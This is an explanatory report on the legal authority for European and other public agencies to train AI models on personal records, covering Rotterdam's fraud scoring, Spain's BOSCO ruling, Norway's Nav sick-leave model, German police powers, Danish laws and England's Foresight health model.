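In tests on past applications, reweighting removed most of the gap between nationalities. But when the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in 2023, the bias reversed, and the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, without being noticeably better at finding real problems.

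Lighthouse Reports suspects that the city set the threshold for flagging too low. More than half the training files had the "investigate" label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A low threshold would explain the extra investigations but not the reversed bias. Chance may have contributed to the bias. If the applicants were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged 146 of the women. An unbiased model would produce a difference at least that large about one time in twelve.

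The Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients, persuaded the city to use fewer variables in Smart Check and leave out age. In March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with the pilot but ended it in November 2023 because of the results, having spent roughly €535,000. It went back to relying on caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

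### Spain's ruling on the BOSCO software

In Spain, the argument was over the hand-written code of BOSCO, a government program that checks who qualifies for an electricity discount. About 5 million households were expected to benefit from the discount when Spain introduced it in 2009, according to FSFE (2026), a group that campaigns for free software. Electricity companies enter an applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a green or red flag with no explanation.

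Civio, a Spanish watchdog foundation, asked for the specifications, test results and source code of the BOSCO program in 2018, after finding that it was turning down some widows who qualified. Spain's transparency council ordered the government to release everything except the code. Two courts upheld that exception, accepting that copyright protected the code and that hackers who studied it might find a way into connected databases of tax and disability records.

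On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court overruled them. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) requires the government to give Civio the code. The judges weighed the secrecy interests against the public's interest in checking that the program followed the law on who gets the discount. Copyright counted for less because the state had written BOSCO itself, for a public purpose. The judges accepted that releasing code can create security risks but thought agencies can usually foresee and design for them. They noted that no independent authority was checking such programs.

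Part of this reasoning applies to trained models. The court held that the reasons for an automated decision lie in the parameters built into the software. In a trained model, those parameters are the weights or the decision trees, so a requester could argue that a right to the code must include the model file. Otherwise an agency could release only the script that fits the trees and reveal almost nothing about whom it flags.

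Disclosing training data is harder to argue for than disclosing code. Civio wanted to compare BOSCO's code with the law line by line. No law specifies how many places a missed language exam should move someone up a fraud list, so outsiders cannot check Rotterdam's decision trees in the same way and have to look at the data to judge whether the trees make sense. That is a good reason to disclose something about the data, but the court in the BOSCO case did not have to consider it. Unlike BOSCO's code, training rows also contain personal information, and Spain's transparency law sets separate limits on disclosing it unless the agency first makes the people unidentifiable.

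Spanish law lets agencies protect their inspection work. That was a weak reason for secrecy in the case of BOSCO, whose criteria were already public, but it would be a stronger one for a fraud model that selects people to investigate. If a private supplier owned the model, the supplier's copyright would also be a stronger reason for secrecy than the state's copyright was for BOSCO.

### What one person can find out

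Under the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. Welfare recipients in Rotterdam did this at the journalists' suggestion and received their risk scores and the variables used to calculate them. If the agency can still identify a past claimant's row in a training set, that claimant could also ask for it, but not for anyone else's.

People subject to a fully automated decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court, the CJEU, explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The credit agency told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and sent her a score that showed very good credit.

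The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed with different data, which is roughly what the journalists did for Sara.

This right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that in an earlier case, *SCHUFA*, the court decided that a credit score counts as such a decision if a lender or other company "draws strongly" on it. Rotterdam could have argued that its scores only started investigations and that officials decided what happened to the benefit. A recipient could have answered that a high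 score was enough to send investigators to their home. Both rulings concern credit checks, so they don't settle the question.

They also give little access to training data. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the credit agency to hand over a year of scores, so that the woman could check the agency's account against other people's results. The CJEU did not give her a direct right to them. If an explanation would involve other people's data or trade secrets, the organisation must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A judge might therefore examine other claimants' records. But the person only has a right to learn how the system used their own data, and it would be hard to extend that right to the records used to train it. Sara could learn that a different family situation would have lowered her rank without learning that the model's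 training data included only 52 people under 27.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect someone and that an organisation bases on the output of a listed high-risk system, such as one that helps decide who gets public benefits. Unlike the GDPR right, it applies even when an official makes the final decision. The organisation must explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. Like the duty to register, the right depends on the Act's delayed high-risk rules, so claimants probably cannot use it before December 2027.

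Article 86 does not mention training data either. A claimant might argue that a gap in the data was a main element of the decision, for instance if the data included hardly anyone their age, but an agency could easily reply that the gap concerns the system and not the claimant's case. The claimant would need to file a records request to find out about the gap, and that might take as long as the journalists' request did.

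## Norway and Germany on whether training needs its own legal authority

A law that lets an agency read a person's file to decide that person's case does not necessarily let it train a model on everyone's files. In 2022, Norway's data protection authority doubted that Norwegian law allowed a welfare agency to train a model to predict long sick leave. In 2025, the German state of Baden-Württemberg proposed to settle the question for its police with a law explicitly allowing them to train software.

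### One file or ten thousand

The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. A company can ask for consent, or show that its legitimate interests outweigh those of the people concerned. These options are of little use to an agency, because claimants who need benefits cannot freely refuse consent, and the GDPR bars public authorities from relying on legitimate interests for their official tasks. Agencies usually rely instead on Article 6(1)(e), which covers processing necessary for a public task. National or EU law must lay down that task. Health data and other sensitive categories need a further ground under Article 9.

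Suppose a law requires a benefits office to obtain the information it needs to decide a claim. The law plainly covers a caseworker who opens a claimant's file, but it is less clear that it covers a programmer who loads 10,000 closed files to train a model, because the programmer isn't deciding a claim. The office could argue that the model will help caseworkers with future claims, and that a law can't sensibly list every tool an office may build. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how precise the law has to be, and European human rights law requires more precision the more deeply the state intrudes.

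### Reusing what people handed over

The office collected the files to pay benefits, so it must also respect purpose limitation. If neither consent nor a specific law covers the new use, the GDPR requires the office to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, how it obtained the data, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect people and what safeguards it has. For the fraud model, these factors are mixed. Paying benefits and detecting fraud are closely linked, and training on an old file barely affects the person in it. But claimants had little choice about providing the information, and the office will use the model to send investigators to other people.

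The GDPR treats reusing data for research or statistics as compatible with the purpose it was collected for, provided there are safeguards. But according to its preamble, statistical results should not support decisions about particular people. The office could use its files to estimate that 10% of claims are fraudulent, but could not rely on the statistics exception for a model that picks out individual claimants. Under the preamble, research includes technological development, which might cover a prototype. It is much harder to describe the work as research once caseworkers use the model on real claims.

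An agency must tell people before it uses their data for a new purpose. If claimants supplied the data themselves, the GDPR exempts the agency only where they already know about the new purpose, although national law can add exceptions. If the data came from someone else, such as a doctor, the agency may skip individual notices that would take disproportionate effort. It must then protect people in other ways, for instance by publishing a notice, though someone who stopped claiming in 2017 is unlikely to check the office's website.

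The office must also carry out a data protection impact assessment if the training is likely to pose a high risk. In it, the office describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. The office should seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", but the GDPR does not require it to publish the assessment.

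People can object to processing based on Article 6(1)(e) for reasons specific to their situation, and the agency must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls this right "largely theoretical" once a model has been trained on the data.

### A model for predicting long sick leave

Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR through the European Economic Area. Its labour and welfare agency, Nav, administers about a third of the state budget. When someone's sick leave reaches 26 weeks, Nav must hold a meeting with them, their employer and the doctor or other professional who certified the leave, unless the meeting is "obviously unnecessary". Nav's advisers have to decide in week 17 whether the meeting is needed, when they can only guess whether the person will be back at work by week 26.

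According to *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), a report by Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, Nav thought it was holding too many unnecessary meetings and built a model to predict how long each sick leave would last. The training data came from people who had previously been on sick leave, and included their diagnoses, earlier absences and text from doctors' sick notes. An adviser would see the prediction, along with three factors that pointed to a longer absence and three that pointed to a shorter one, and then decide whether to call a meeting.

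People on sick leave must attend a meeting if Nav calls them to one, and in the worst case could lose their sick pay by staying away. Those who are not called can still ask for a meeting, but Datatilsynet noted that not everyone has the resources to do so. Nav therefore treated failing to call a needed meeting as a worse error than calling an unnecessary one.

The model's prediction, the length of an employee's absence, also differed slightly from the legal question of whether a meeting would be useful. A pregnant employee, for example, may be on leave for months and not need a meeting, so even a perfect forecast could lead an adviser to the wrong decision.

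### Datatilsynet's split answer

Nav took the nearly finished model to Datatilsynet's sandbox, a programme in which the regulator works through legal questions with selected organisations. The regulator's conclusions in the sandbox are non-binding advice.

Nav based its authority in national law on the rule on meetings, a general power to collect information for its tasks, and the duty to look into a case properly before deciding it. Datatilsynet accepted that these could cover using the model to support advisers, if the use was necessary and proportionate, but doubted that they covered developing it. On a natural reading, the rules concern whether one person needs a meeting, whereas training would use far more data, much of it about the health of people no longer on sick leave. Datatilsynet wanted a clear law for such an intrusive step.

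It also made lawful development a condition for using the model, so legal authority for use alone was not enough for Nav. Datatilsynet's *NAV*, an English summary, describes a wider problem in which legislators have rarely worded the laws behind public records to let agencies train models on them.

Predictability seems a better reason for requiring a clearer law for training than the volume and sensitivity of the data, which Datatilsynet relied on. People on sick leave can expect Nav to read their file when it arranges their meeting, but they are unlikely to guess from a rule about meetings that Nav might still be using their doctor's notes years later to make predictions about strangers. This seems to answer a critic who could argue that use needs the clearer law, because a prediction can bring a current patient into a compulsory meeting while training does nothing directly to former patients.

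Datatilsynet's condition looks less secure, because under the European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion, Nav might be able to use an anonymous model even if it had lacked authority to build it. But a public agency can hardly plan to build a model unlawfully in order to use it later.

Checking the model for discrimination raised the same problem. Nav could compare outcomes by age, sex or diagnosis, using information it already relied on. Datatilsynet also suggested looking at people with caring responsibilities, but Nav would need a separate legal assessment if it had to bring in new data to identify them. A strict rule on reuse can therefore make discrimination harder to detect.

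Datatilsynet gave a similar answer about DAM, a tool that supports public bodies' decisions on archiving and record-keeping. The public bodies had a legal basis for using the tool, but it was uncertain whether they could continue training the model on non-anonymised personal data.

### What Nav and parliament did next

Nav's data staff had already raised this difficulty in a 2021 presentation. They described the move from analysing data to developing a product as fluid in practice, and asked whether the law treated the two as entirely different things.

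Riksrevisjonen, Norway's auditor general, returned to the question in September 2024 in *Bruk av kunstig intelligens i staten*. More than two and a half years after Datatilsynet's warning, Nav's legal basis was still unresolved, while the state pension fund, which answers to the same ministry, had a clear legal basis in its own law. The government had said in its 2020 AI strategy that it would review rules that stood in the way of useful AI, but the auditors found that nobody had done so. The digitalisation ministry considered this each ministry's responsibility.

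About 40% of the officials who answered the auditors' survey found it hard to protect privacy when developing AI. The auditors also noticed that the finance and health ministries had worked on clearer legal grounds and that their sectors had some of the most AI projects. They did not claim that one had caused the other. Hospitals and tax offices also have more data and specialists than most agencies, which could also explain the number of projects.

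The sandbox drew mixed reviews. Only five state projects had taken part since 2020, and one participant complained that its question was never answered. Nav's *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), a response to Norway's proposed AI law, warns that conclusions from early sandbox projects could become the accepted answer even though people did not yet understand the law well when they reached them. The warning concerned a new sandbox for the EU's AI Act, but Nav's own case shows why the agency might worry.

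Andresen and Nygaard (2026) report in *Menneske og maskin* that by April 2026 Nav was sorting new jobseekers with a simple rule-based tool. They tested a more advanced research prototype on Nav advisers, who liked the time it could save, but concluded that the legal framework for such tools was not necessarily in place. Nav's advisers have an internal AI service, Bob, which receives 4,000 queries a day. But Skårderud (2026) reports in *Ingen vedtak i Nav fattes av KI* that the agency's technology director had no plans yet to let AI steer casework.

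Norway's parliament, Stortinget, has dealt with other agencies one at a time. In its 2025–26 session it passed *Lovvedtak 71*, which lets the state housing bank use personal data from housing-benefit cases to test, run and develop its IT systems, but only if using anonymous or fictitious data would make the job impossible or disproportionately difficult. The government's proposal, *Endringar i bustøttelova (handsaming av personopplysningar og automatiserte avgjerder)*, explains that the clause was meant to make the bank's authority clear. In the same session Stortinget passed a stricter clause on testing and development, apparently for border control. It requires the agency to keep the data separate and give only specially authorised staff access to it.

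### When real files are necessary

The housing bank's condition works well for ordinary software. A programmer can test whether a form calculates a benefit correctly by inventing an applicant. Invented applicants are much less useful for training, because they contain only the patterns that somebody put into them.

Anonymous data can sometimes do the job. If the benefits office's fraud model used nothing except the claimant's district, the programmers would need only four numbers: 160 frauds and 3,840 other files in the North, and 40 frauds and 3,960 other files in the South. These totals produce exactly the same model as the 8,000 individual files. But with 20 yes-or-no fields, the number of possible combinations is

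$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

or about 131 for every file. Many of the combinations that occur would then describe a single claimant, and the table would no longer be anonymous. A strict regulator could use the condition to make an agency justify each extra field. A lenient one could accept that the agency wanted a detailed model and therefore needed the detailed files.

The clause also uses the word "develop" without mentioning machine learning, which the bank could reasonably read as permission to train a model. One could object that Datatilsynet asked for a clear law, and that an applicant for housing benefit would probably take "develop IT systems" to mean fixing the website.

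### Baden-Württemberg's police

Policing mostly falls under a separate 2016 EU directive rather than the GDPR. Police may reuse data for another law-enforcement purpose if a law authorises it and the reuse is necessary and proportionate. They also have more freedom than a benefits office to delay or withhold notice to the people concerned, so the text of the law may be the only warning a witness or suspect gets that their data could be reused.

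In July 2025 Baden-Württemberg (2025) published a draft law that would let its police develop, train, test, validate and monitor IT products. The government wanted the police to be able to build their own software and depend less on foreign products, especially from outside Europe. It promised legal, technical and organisational requirements to keep personal data well protected.

Independence from foreign suppliers is a good reason to build software in-house, but it has little bearing on whose data the police should use. "IT products" could mean a program that transcribes interviews or one that scores people for risk, and a legislator might allow the first but refuse the second.

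Police files also describe many people who are not suspected of anything. A burglary file might name one suspect, the couple who live in the house and three neighbours who heard a noise. The resolution *Automatisierte Datenanalyse durch Polizeibehörden verfassungskonform gestalten!* (2025), from Germany's conference of data protection authorities (Datenschutzkonferenz), points out that police data analysis can affect victims and witnesses as well as offenders. It concerns police data search software, which the same draft law would have introduced, but a training set made from police files would contain the same people.

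Baden-Württemberg's interior ministry sent the state's commissioner a revised draft on 22 May, and the commissioner replied on 5 June in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2025). The state then published the draft on its public consultation website in July. It amended its police act on 18 November, according to Baden-Württemberg's *Polizeigesetz* (2020). The July draft is evidence only of what the government proposed.

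Germany's Constitutional Court has set limits that any such power would have to respect. In 2016 it held that police may generally reuse data from intrusive surveillance for a new purpose only if they could lawfully collect the data again for that purpose by comparable means. Training fits this test badly, because a judge may allow a wiretap to prevent a terrorist attack but would not allow one to improve a speech-recognition program. Applied strictly, the test would keep wiretap transcripts out of training sets. The police could argue, much as Nav did, that building a tool is part of the work it will later support.

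In 2023 the court also found that laws in Hesse and Hamburg gave the police too much freedom to analyse their data automatically. The ruling suggests that a statute does not satisfy the constitution merely by mentioning a technique if it leaves the police to decide when and on whom to use it. The court did not decide what a training clause must contain.

### Denmark's separate laws

Denmark also applies the GDPR, but Küçüksu and Olsen, writing in the Danish journal *Politica*, find no single clear legal authority there for public-sector AI that uses personal data. Instead, they find scattered clauses covering particular services, including student grants and employment services. They think this uncertainty, along with critical statements from Denmark's data protection authority, helped create a "digital graveyard" of AI systems that the state spent millions on and agencies shelved before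 use.

The employment clause is the most concrete. KL, the national association of municipalities, explains in a presentation for municipalities that the law lets them use AI to summarise cases, profile jobseekers and suggest measures. They may also develop AI and train models, but AI may not make the decisions. This directly answers Nav's question, because the same clause authorises both developing and using AI. But the permission also covers employment-related work under laws on sickness benefit, social assistance, disability and integration, so a person who reads it still does not know which model might be trained on their file.

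A draft Danish law on care for older people leaves even more undecided. Ældreministeriet, the responsible ministry, proposed letting the minister set rules from July 2026 on developing and using AI, including rules on personal data. Dataetisk Råd (2025), which advises Denmark's government and parliament on data ethics, submitted a response although it was not on the ministry's list of bodies to consult.

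### What a parliamentary debate adds

| Clause | What it permits | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, housing benefit | Testing, running and developing IT systems | Only if anonymous or fictitious data will not do |
| Norway, apparently border control | Testing and development | Separate data, specially authorised staff |
| Baden-Württemberg, July 2025 draft | Developing, training, testing, validating and monitoring IT products | Legal, technical and organisational requirements |
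| Denmark, employment services | Developing and using AI, including training models | AI may not make decisions |
| Denmark, eldercare draft | Ministerial rules on developing and using AI | Depends on the minister's rules |

A bill gives people a chance to object before an agency opens the files. They don't need to prove that their own records are in the training set, or even that a model exists. The government has to publish its reasons, and an ethics council can comment without being invited. Rotterdam built its fraud model without any of this, and most of the people in its training data could not have known there was anything to object to.

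Once the bill passes, however, objectors lose their best legal argument. A former patient could tell Nav that no law allowed it to train on old sick notes. If a jobseeker in Denmark said the same, the authorities would cite the employment law. The jobseeker could still argue that a particular use was unnecessary or disproportionate, but that is harder to show without knowing what the model does. If the clause is broad enough to cover every future model, the public gives up the argument that no law allows the training in return for a single debate, held before anyone has designed the software.

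A narrower law could keep much of the benefit. It might specify the purpose, the groups of people and the years of the files, rule out free-text notes unless the agency shows it needs them, and require public notice some months before training. The agency would have to return to parliament for a very different model, which would be slow, but Norway's experience suggests that having no clear law can also be slow.

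### The EU's proposed changes

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, also proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR, which would have confirmed that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, member states opposed the addition in a compromise text of 15 April 2026.

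The Commission's proposal would have done little for Nav or the benefits office, because legitimate interests are almost entirely a private-sector ground. KL, the association of Danish municipalities, made this complaint in its response to the proposal. It wanted equally clear and flexible options for public authorities, since municipalities would still need Article 6(1)(e) of the GDPR and an accompanying national law.

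Two other proposals might have mattered more. One would have made an exception for sensitive data that turns up incidentally in AI training. Nav could hardly have used it for diagnoses, which it included on purpose, but an office training a model on old letters might have. The other, Article 41a, would have given a body other than the European Data Protection Board a say in what counts as "personal data". A narrower definition could have taken some coded training sets outside the GDPR, which would have removed the question of legal authority for them. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary that favoured the changes, regretted in June that the member states had followed the data protection authorities' advice to delete Article 41a. It also treated the exception for sensitive data as dropped.

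Agencies may be able to rely on the wording on research. The Council of the EU's February draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), describes research and technology development as belonging in "academic, industry and other settings". An agency could argue that its own data team is one of those settings. It would still have to explain why a model that advisers use on real cases counts as research, and it would need a separate legal basis for using the model on those cases.

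## England's Foresight model and the health records it was trained on

Foresight is an AI model that predicts people's future illnesses and treatments from their medical histories. Researchers trained it on records of about 57 million people, roughly the population of England, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The records included data that NHS England, which runs the country's health service, had collected from family doctors (GPs) for research on Covid-19. In 2025 the GPs' representatives objected that nobody had told them about the AI model, and NHS England paused the project.

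### How Foresight predicts illness

A language model learns to predict the next word in a text, and Foresight learns to predict the next event in a medical record. Ellershaw (2025), in *Foresight*, a set of slides by one of the developers, describes a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, which includes standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. A record might run: female, aged 52, 2020, asthma, inhaler, Covid-19, hospital admission. During training, the computer adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded histories as probable as possible. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its events, each depending on the events before it:

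$$P(e_1,\dots,e_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(e_t\mid e_1,\dots,e_{t-1})$$

To make a forecast, the model continues a patient's record many times. If 80 of 1,000 continuations include a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk is 8%.

Nobody has to label these records, unlike the benefits office's closed cases, because the model learns to predict the next event, which is already in the record. But a record contains only what the health service noticed and wrote down. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the development of a generative AI model*, Wahbi El-Bouri of the University of Liverpool warned that NHS data often has large gaps and errors, and contains little about healthy people, who rarely see a doctor.

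The model is small by current standards, with 243 million parameters, and took four days to train on eight Nvidia chips. Ball (2025), in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*, describes it as using Meta's Llama 2 model. According to Ellershaw's slides, however, the team used a Llama design and started from random parameters. Everything the model has learned therefore comes from patients' records, and the team has no earlier version trained without them to go back to.

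### The records and the secure environment

NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* puts the training data at more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. Ellershaw's figure is about 8 billion. These totals work out to between 140 and 175 events per person.

The two main public descriptions also differ on which records the team used. HDR UK's *CCU078*, the project's entry in a public catalogue, lists 29 datasets that the project accessed. They include the GP data and records of hospital visits, deaths, vaccinations, prescriptions, maternity care, mental health services and talking therapies. Ellershaw mentions eight datasets without naming them. Perhaps the team had access to 29 and trained on eight, but someone who had been treated for depression could not tell from either document whether their therapy records went into the model.

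Researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London built Foresight inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a computing platform where approved researchers can analyse records without removing them. The trained model also stays on the platform, and NHS staff check any results before they leave it. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but could not see the data or the model. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), arranged the researchers' access.

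### The doctors' objection

The team announced Foresight on 7 May 2025. On 29 May the Joint GP IT Committee, which speaks for the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), emailed NHS England. It questioned whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. The committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator.

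Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that within a week NHS England had paused the project and asked its data protection officer to review it. NHS England's published replies did not commit it to the self-referral. David Wrigley of the BMA said patients needed to know that proper safeguards were in place if their conversations with GPs were used to train AI. He also wanted NHS England's assurances in writing, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

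NHS England had begun reviewing this use of data before the doctors wrote. According to minutes published by NHS England (2025), its data advisers heard on 15 May that the use was "novel" and that staff were examining the data and the governance of such projects. The doctors' email then brought the project to a halt.

### What the approvals covered

NHS England replied that researchers had worked under a data sharing agreement and that the GP Profession Advisory Group, which includes members from the BMA and the RCGP, had reviewed it. This was accurate, but the doctors could also truthfully say they had not known about Foresight, because the agreement covered a whole programme of Covid-19 research. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), the minutes of a meeting on 12 June, dates the GP group's reviews to June 2020 and July 2021, more than two years before Foresight was approved.

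medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint from a campaign group for medical privacy, explains how new projects got in. HDR UK's centre had its own board, which approved individual projects under the general agreement. The group found no mention of Foresight in the earlier minutes of either NHS England's data advisers or the GP group.

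| Date | Step | Did it cover Foresight? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020, July 2021 | GP advisory group reviews the general agreement | No, the project did not exist |
| December 2023 | Foresight gets its approval, apparently from the centre's board | Yes |
| February 2024 | NHS England's data advisers discuss the general agreement | Not according to the minutes, medConfidential reports |
| May 2025 | NHS England briefs its data advisers on Foresight | Yes, but after the training |

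medConfidential accuses HDR UK of exploiting the arrangement and deceiving NHS England. The same facts also fit a duller explanation, in which a fast procedure from the start of the pandemic stayed in place and nobody asked whether it was suitable for training an AI model on the whole population.

### Was it Covid-19 research?

The GP data was available only for research related to Covid-19, so the dispute was partly about purpose limitation. According to ICT&health, a Dutch trade magazine, the researchers believed that their work qualified for pandemic exemptions from the usual data rules. They planned to test how well the model predicted some 1,500 diseases, both in the 30 days after a Covid-19 infection and throughout 2023. Because the pandemic delayed treatment for many other illnesses, they could argue that nearly any disease in those years was relevant.

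The project's other aims were much broader. The first aim on Ellershaw's slides was to show that the NHS could train AI on national data at scale, and the last was to stimulate debate about how the NHS should use its data. In its case study, NHS England anticipated uses beyond Covid-19.

NHS England's advisers judged eight other projects awaiting approval under the same agreement, but never voted on whether Foresight qualified. They supported four and rejected four, though medConfidential says they rejected the majority. Most of the rejections were because Covid-19 was not central enough to the project. One supported project aimed partly to improve predictions of stroke and dementia, so a prediction model could win approval. Foresight still looks closer to the rejected projects, because the same design would work equally well on records from years without a pandemic.

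### Controllers, notices and opt-outs

British data protection law, which still largely follows the GDPR, places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. RCGP (2025) described GPs as controllers of their patients' records. NHS England held the national copy. The data sharing agreement named sixteen universities as controllers, including UCL and King's. It did not name HDR UK, although the charity had applied for the data and its centre chose the projects. medConfidential argues that this made HDR UK a controller in practice, which seems plausible because choosing projects comes close to deciding what the data is for. A patient who wanted to object would have had trouble working out which organisation to contact.

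Patients could have read about Foresight before the announcement only if they knew where to look. NHS England tells the public that it lists data projects in a register, but medConfidential found only the general agreement listed there. HDR UK's centre had a page about Foresight, and the catalogue entry explained fairly clearly that the model would learn "from past patient data, to predict the future", but few patients would have heard of either website. Britain's algorithm register would have come too late to help.

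Patients in England have two main ways to opt out of such uses. They can tell their GP surgery not to share their records for purposes other than their own care, and the pandemic collection left out patients who had done so. They can also register a national opt-out, which covers confidential information from across the health service. According to medConfidential, NHS England did not apply the national opt-out to the pandemic data, relying on an exception for Covid-19 work. The training set therefore probably included the hospital records of patients who had opted out only at their surgery, and both the GP and hospital records of patients who had used only the national opt-out.

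medConfidential accepts that the exception was legitimate for pandemic research. If Foresight was something else, NHS England needed another reason to disregard the national opt-out. By medConfidential's account it had one, since it considered that records without names, held under contract, were not personal data at all. That position is hard to square with NHS England's promise to have its data protection officer check that the project complied with the GDPR, a law that applies only to personal data.

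### A life history without a name

NHS England removed names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers and gave each patient a code, or pseudonym, that links all their events. medConfidential quotes ICO guidance that treats such data as personal. It gives the example of a woman with three children, whose records still contain the dates of the births. Anyone who knows those dates and can search the data could find all her other diagnoses.

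Suppose 50,000 women each had three births within the same five years, or 1,826 days. The number of possible sets of three dates is about

$$\frac{1{,}826^3}{6} \approx 1 \text{ billion}$$

If births fell at random, the chance that another of these women shared all three dates with her would be about one in 20,000. Real pregnancies are spaced out, which raises the chance somewhat, but the dates would still single out nearly every woman in the group. According to DESIblitz, Michael Chapman, an NHS England data official, conceded that nobody could be completely certain that no one could be identified from the data.

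The secure environment reduces this danger by limiting who can search. It does not make the records anonymous.

Foresight was trained on only about 33 events for every parranged parameter, so it cannot have memorised everything, and its tokens may record time more coarsely than exact dates. The main concern is that it memorised unusual histories, a risk France's regulator has warned about for models in general. Someone who knows part of a patient's history could enter it and see whether the model produces a rare later diagnosis more often than it would have without that patient's record. NHS England promotes Foresight as a way to study rare diseases and minority groups, which smaller datasets often miss, so the patients the model might help most are also among those it is most likely to expose.

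medConfidential complained that the researchers had not assessed how they would prove that the model contained no personal data. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that building powerful generative health models that protect privacy was still an unsolved problem, and that such models should stay under strict NHS control. Foresight's developers had at least followed that last piece of advice.

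### Removing one patient from the model

If a patient opts out after training, the reliable remedy is to retrain the model without that patient's records. This would be fairly easy for Foresight, because training takes four days on eight chips (768 chip-hours). The team could collect withdrawals for six months and then retrain once for all of them.

Finding the patient's rows is harder. The researchers see only pseudonyms, so NHS England would have to work out which one belonged to the patient. It presumably could, since it replaced the NHS numbers with the pseudonyms. Retraining without the patient also requires the original records, and NHS England's advisers warned in June 2025 that the data used to train models under this agreement would not be readily available once the programme ended. After that, NHS England could keep or delete the whole model, but could not remove one person by retraining.

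One technique for "machine unlearning" would reduce the retraining needed to remove a patient. Developers could split the 57 million patients into 100 groups, train a small model on each and average the predictions. To remove one patient, they would retrain only one small model. But a disease that affects one person in 50,000 would appear in about 11 patients per group, compared with 1,140 in the full data, so predictions for rare diseases would probably be less accurate. Retraining would also take more computing if the team added doctors' notes, blood tests and scans, as it plans to.

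### Why the doctors succeeded

The doctors' objection to the use of the data stopped further work, at least for a time. Because it came after the training, it did not remove anyone's medical history from the model.

It also affected other projects. The 5 June minutes of NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) record that NHS England had already barred new projects under the agreement and would bring the last ones to its advisers. Researchers had to narrow two of the four rejected projects to fit the permission, and in October the advisers found that Covid-19 was now central enough to both, according to NHS England's minutes.

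A patient would have struggled to do any of this. One reader of Digital Health's article asked how to check whether the model had used their data and whether their GP would know, but the GPs' representatives had only just found out about the project themselves. A patient who did discover it might have been told that the records were no longer personal data and that no right to object applied.

The doctors could point to a missing review, because NHS England had promised their representatives a say whenever someone applied to use GP data. They did not have to prove that any particular person was in the training set. They already had a joint committee that dealt with NHS England, which also needs GPs' cooperation on many other matters. As controllers of the original records, they also had their own responsibilities to protect.

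But doctors represent patients imperfectly, in part because they have an interest in keeping control over records. Nobody asked patients about the pause either, and a patient with a rare disease might have wanted the research to continue.

### The position in late 2026

A July 2026 copy of NHS England's case study, last edited on 14 July 2025, still described Foresight as "currently paused". A limited web search in December 2026 turned up no published outcome of the data protection officer's review, no finding by the regulator, and no sign that anyone had restarted the project or deleted the model. Any of these may have happened without publicity.

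medConfidential had sent its complaint in July 2025. In September the regulator answered a records request for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight by withholding part of it, according to ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). The log entry does not reveal what the regulator thought of the project.

Meanwhile the government moved to open the pandemic data to other research. MediFormatica's *joint GP IT committee* reports that in November 2025 the health department was planning a formal direction called "GP Data for Consented Research" despite doctors' concerns. medConfidential's *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you* reports that by March 2026 the health secretary had signed a direction giving GP data to UK Biobank, a large health study. Biobank's participants had volunteered for research, unlike the people in Foresight's training data, but medConfidential says the direction gave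 GPs no choice because NHS England already held the records.

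## South Korea's airport face images

Between 2019 and 2021, South Korea's Ministry of Justice let private companies improve their own face-recognition products by training them on about 170 million records of people entering and leaving the country. The privacy regulator later found the training lawful but fined the ministry 1 million won, about $700, for failing to tell the public properly that it had outsourced the work.

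### What the companies received

The justice ministry and the Ministry of Science and ICT agreed on the project in April 2019, according to Hankyoreh's *S. Korean government provided 170M facial images obtained in immigration process* (2021). They wanted to replace fingerprint checks at airport immigration with a system that could recognise faces and track people, and to help Korean AI companies compete.

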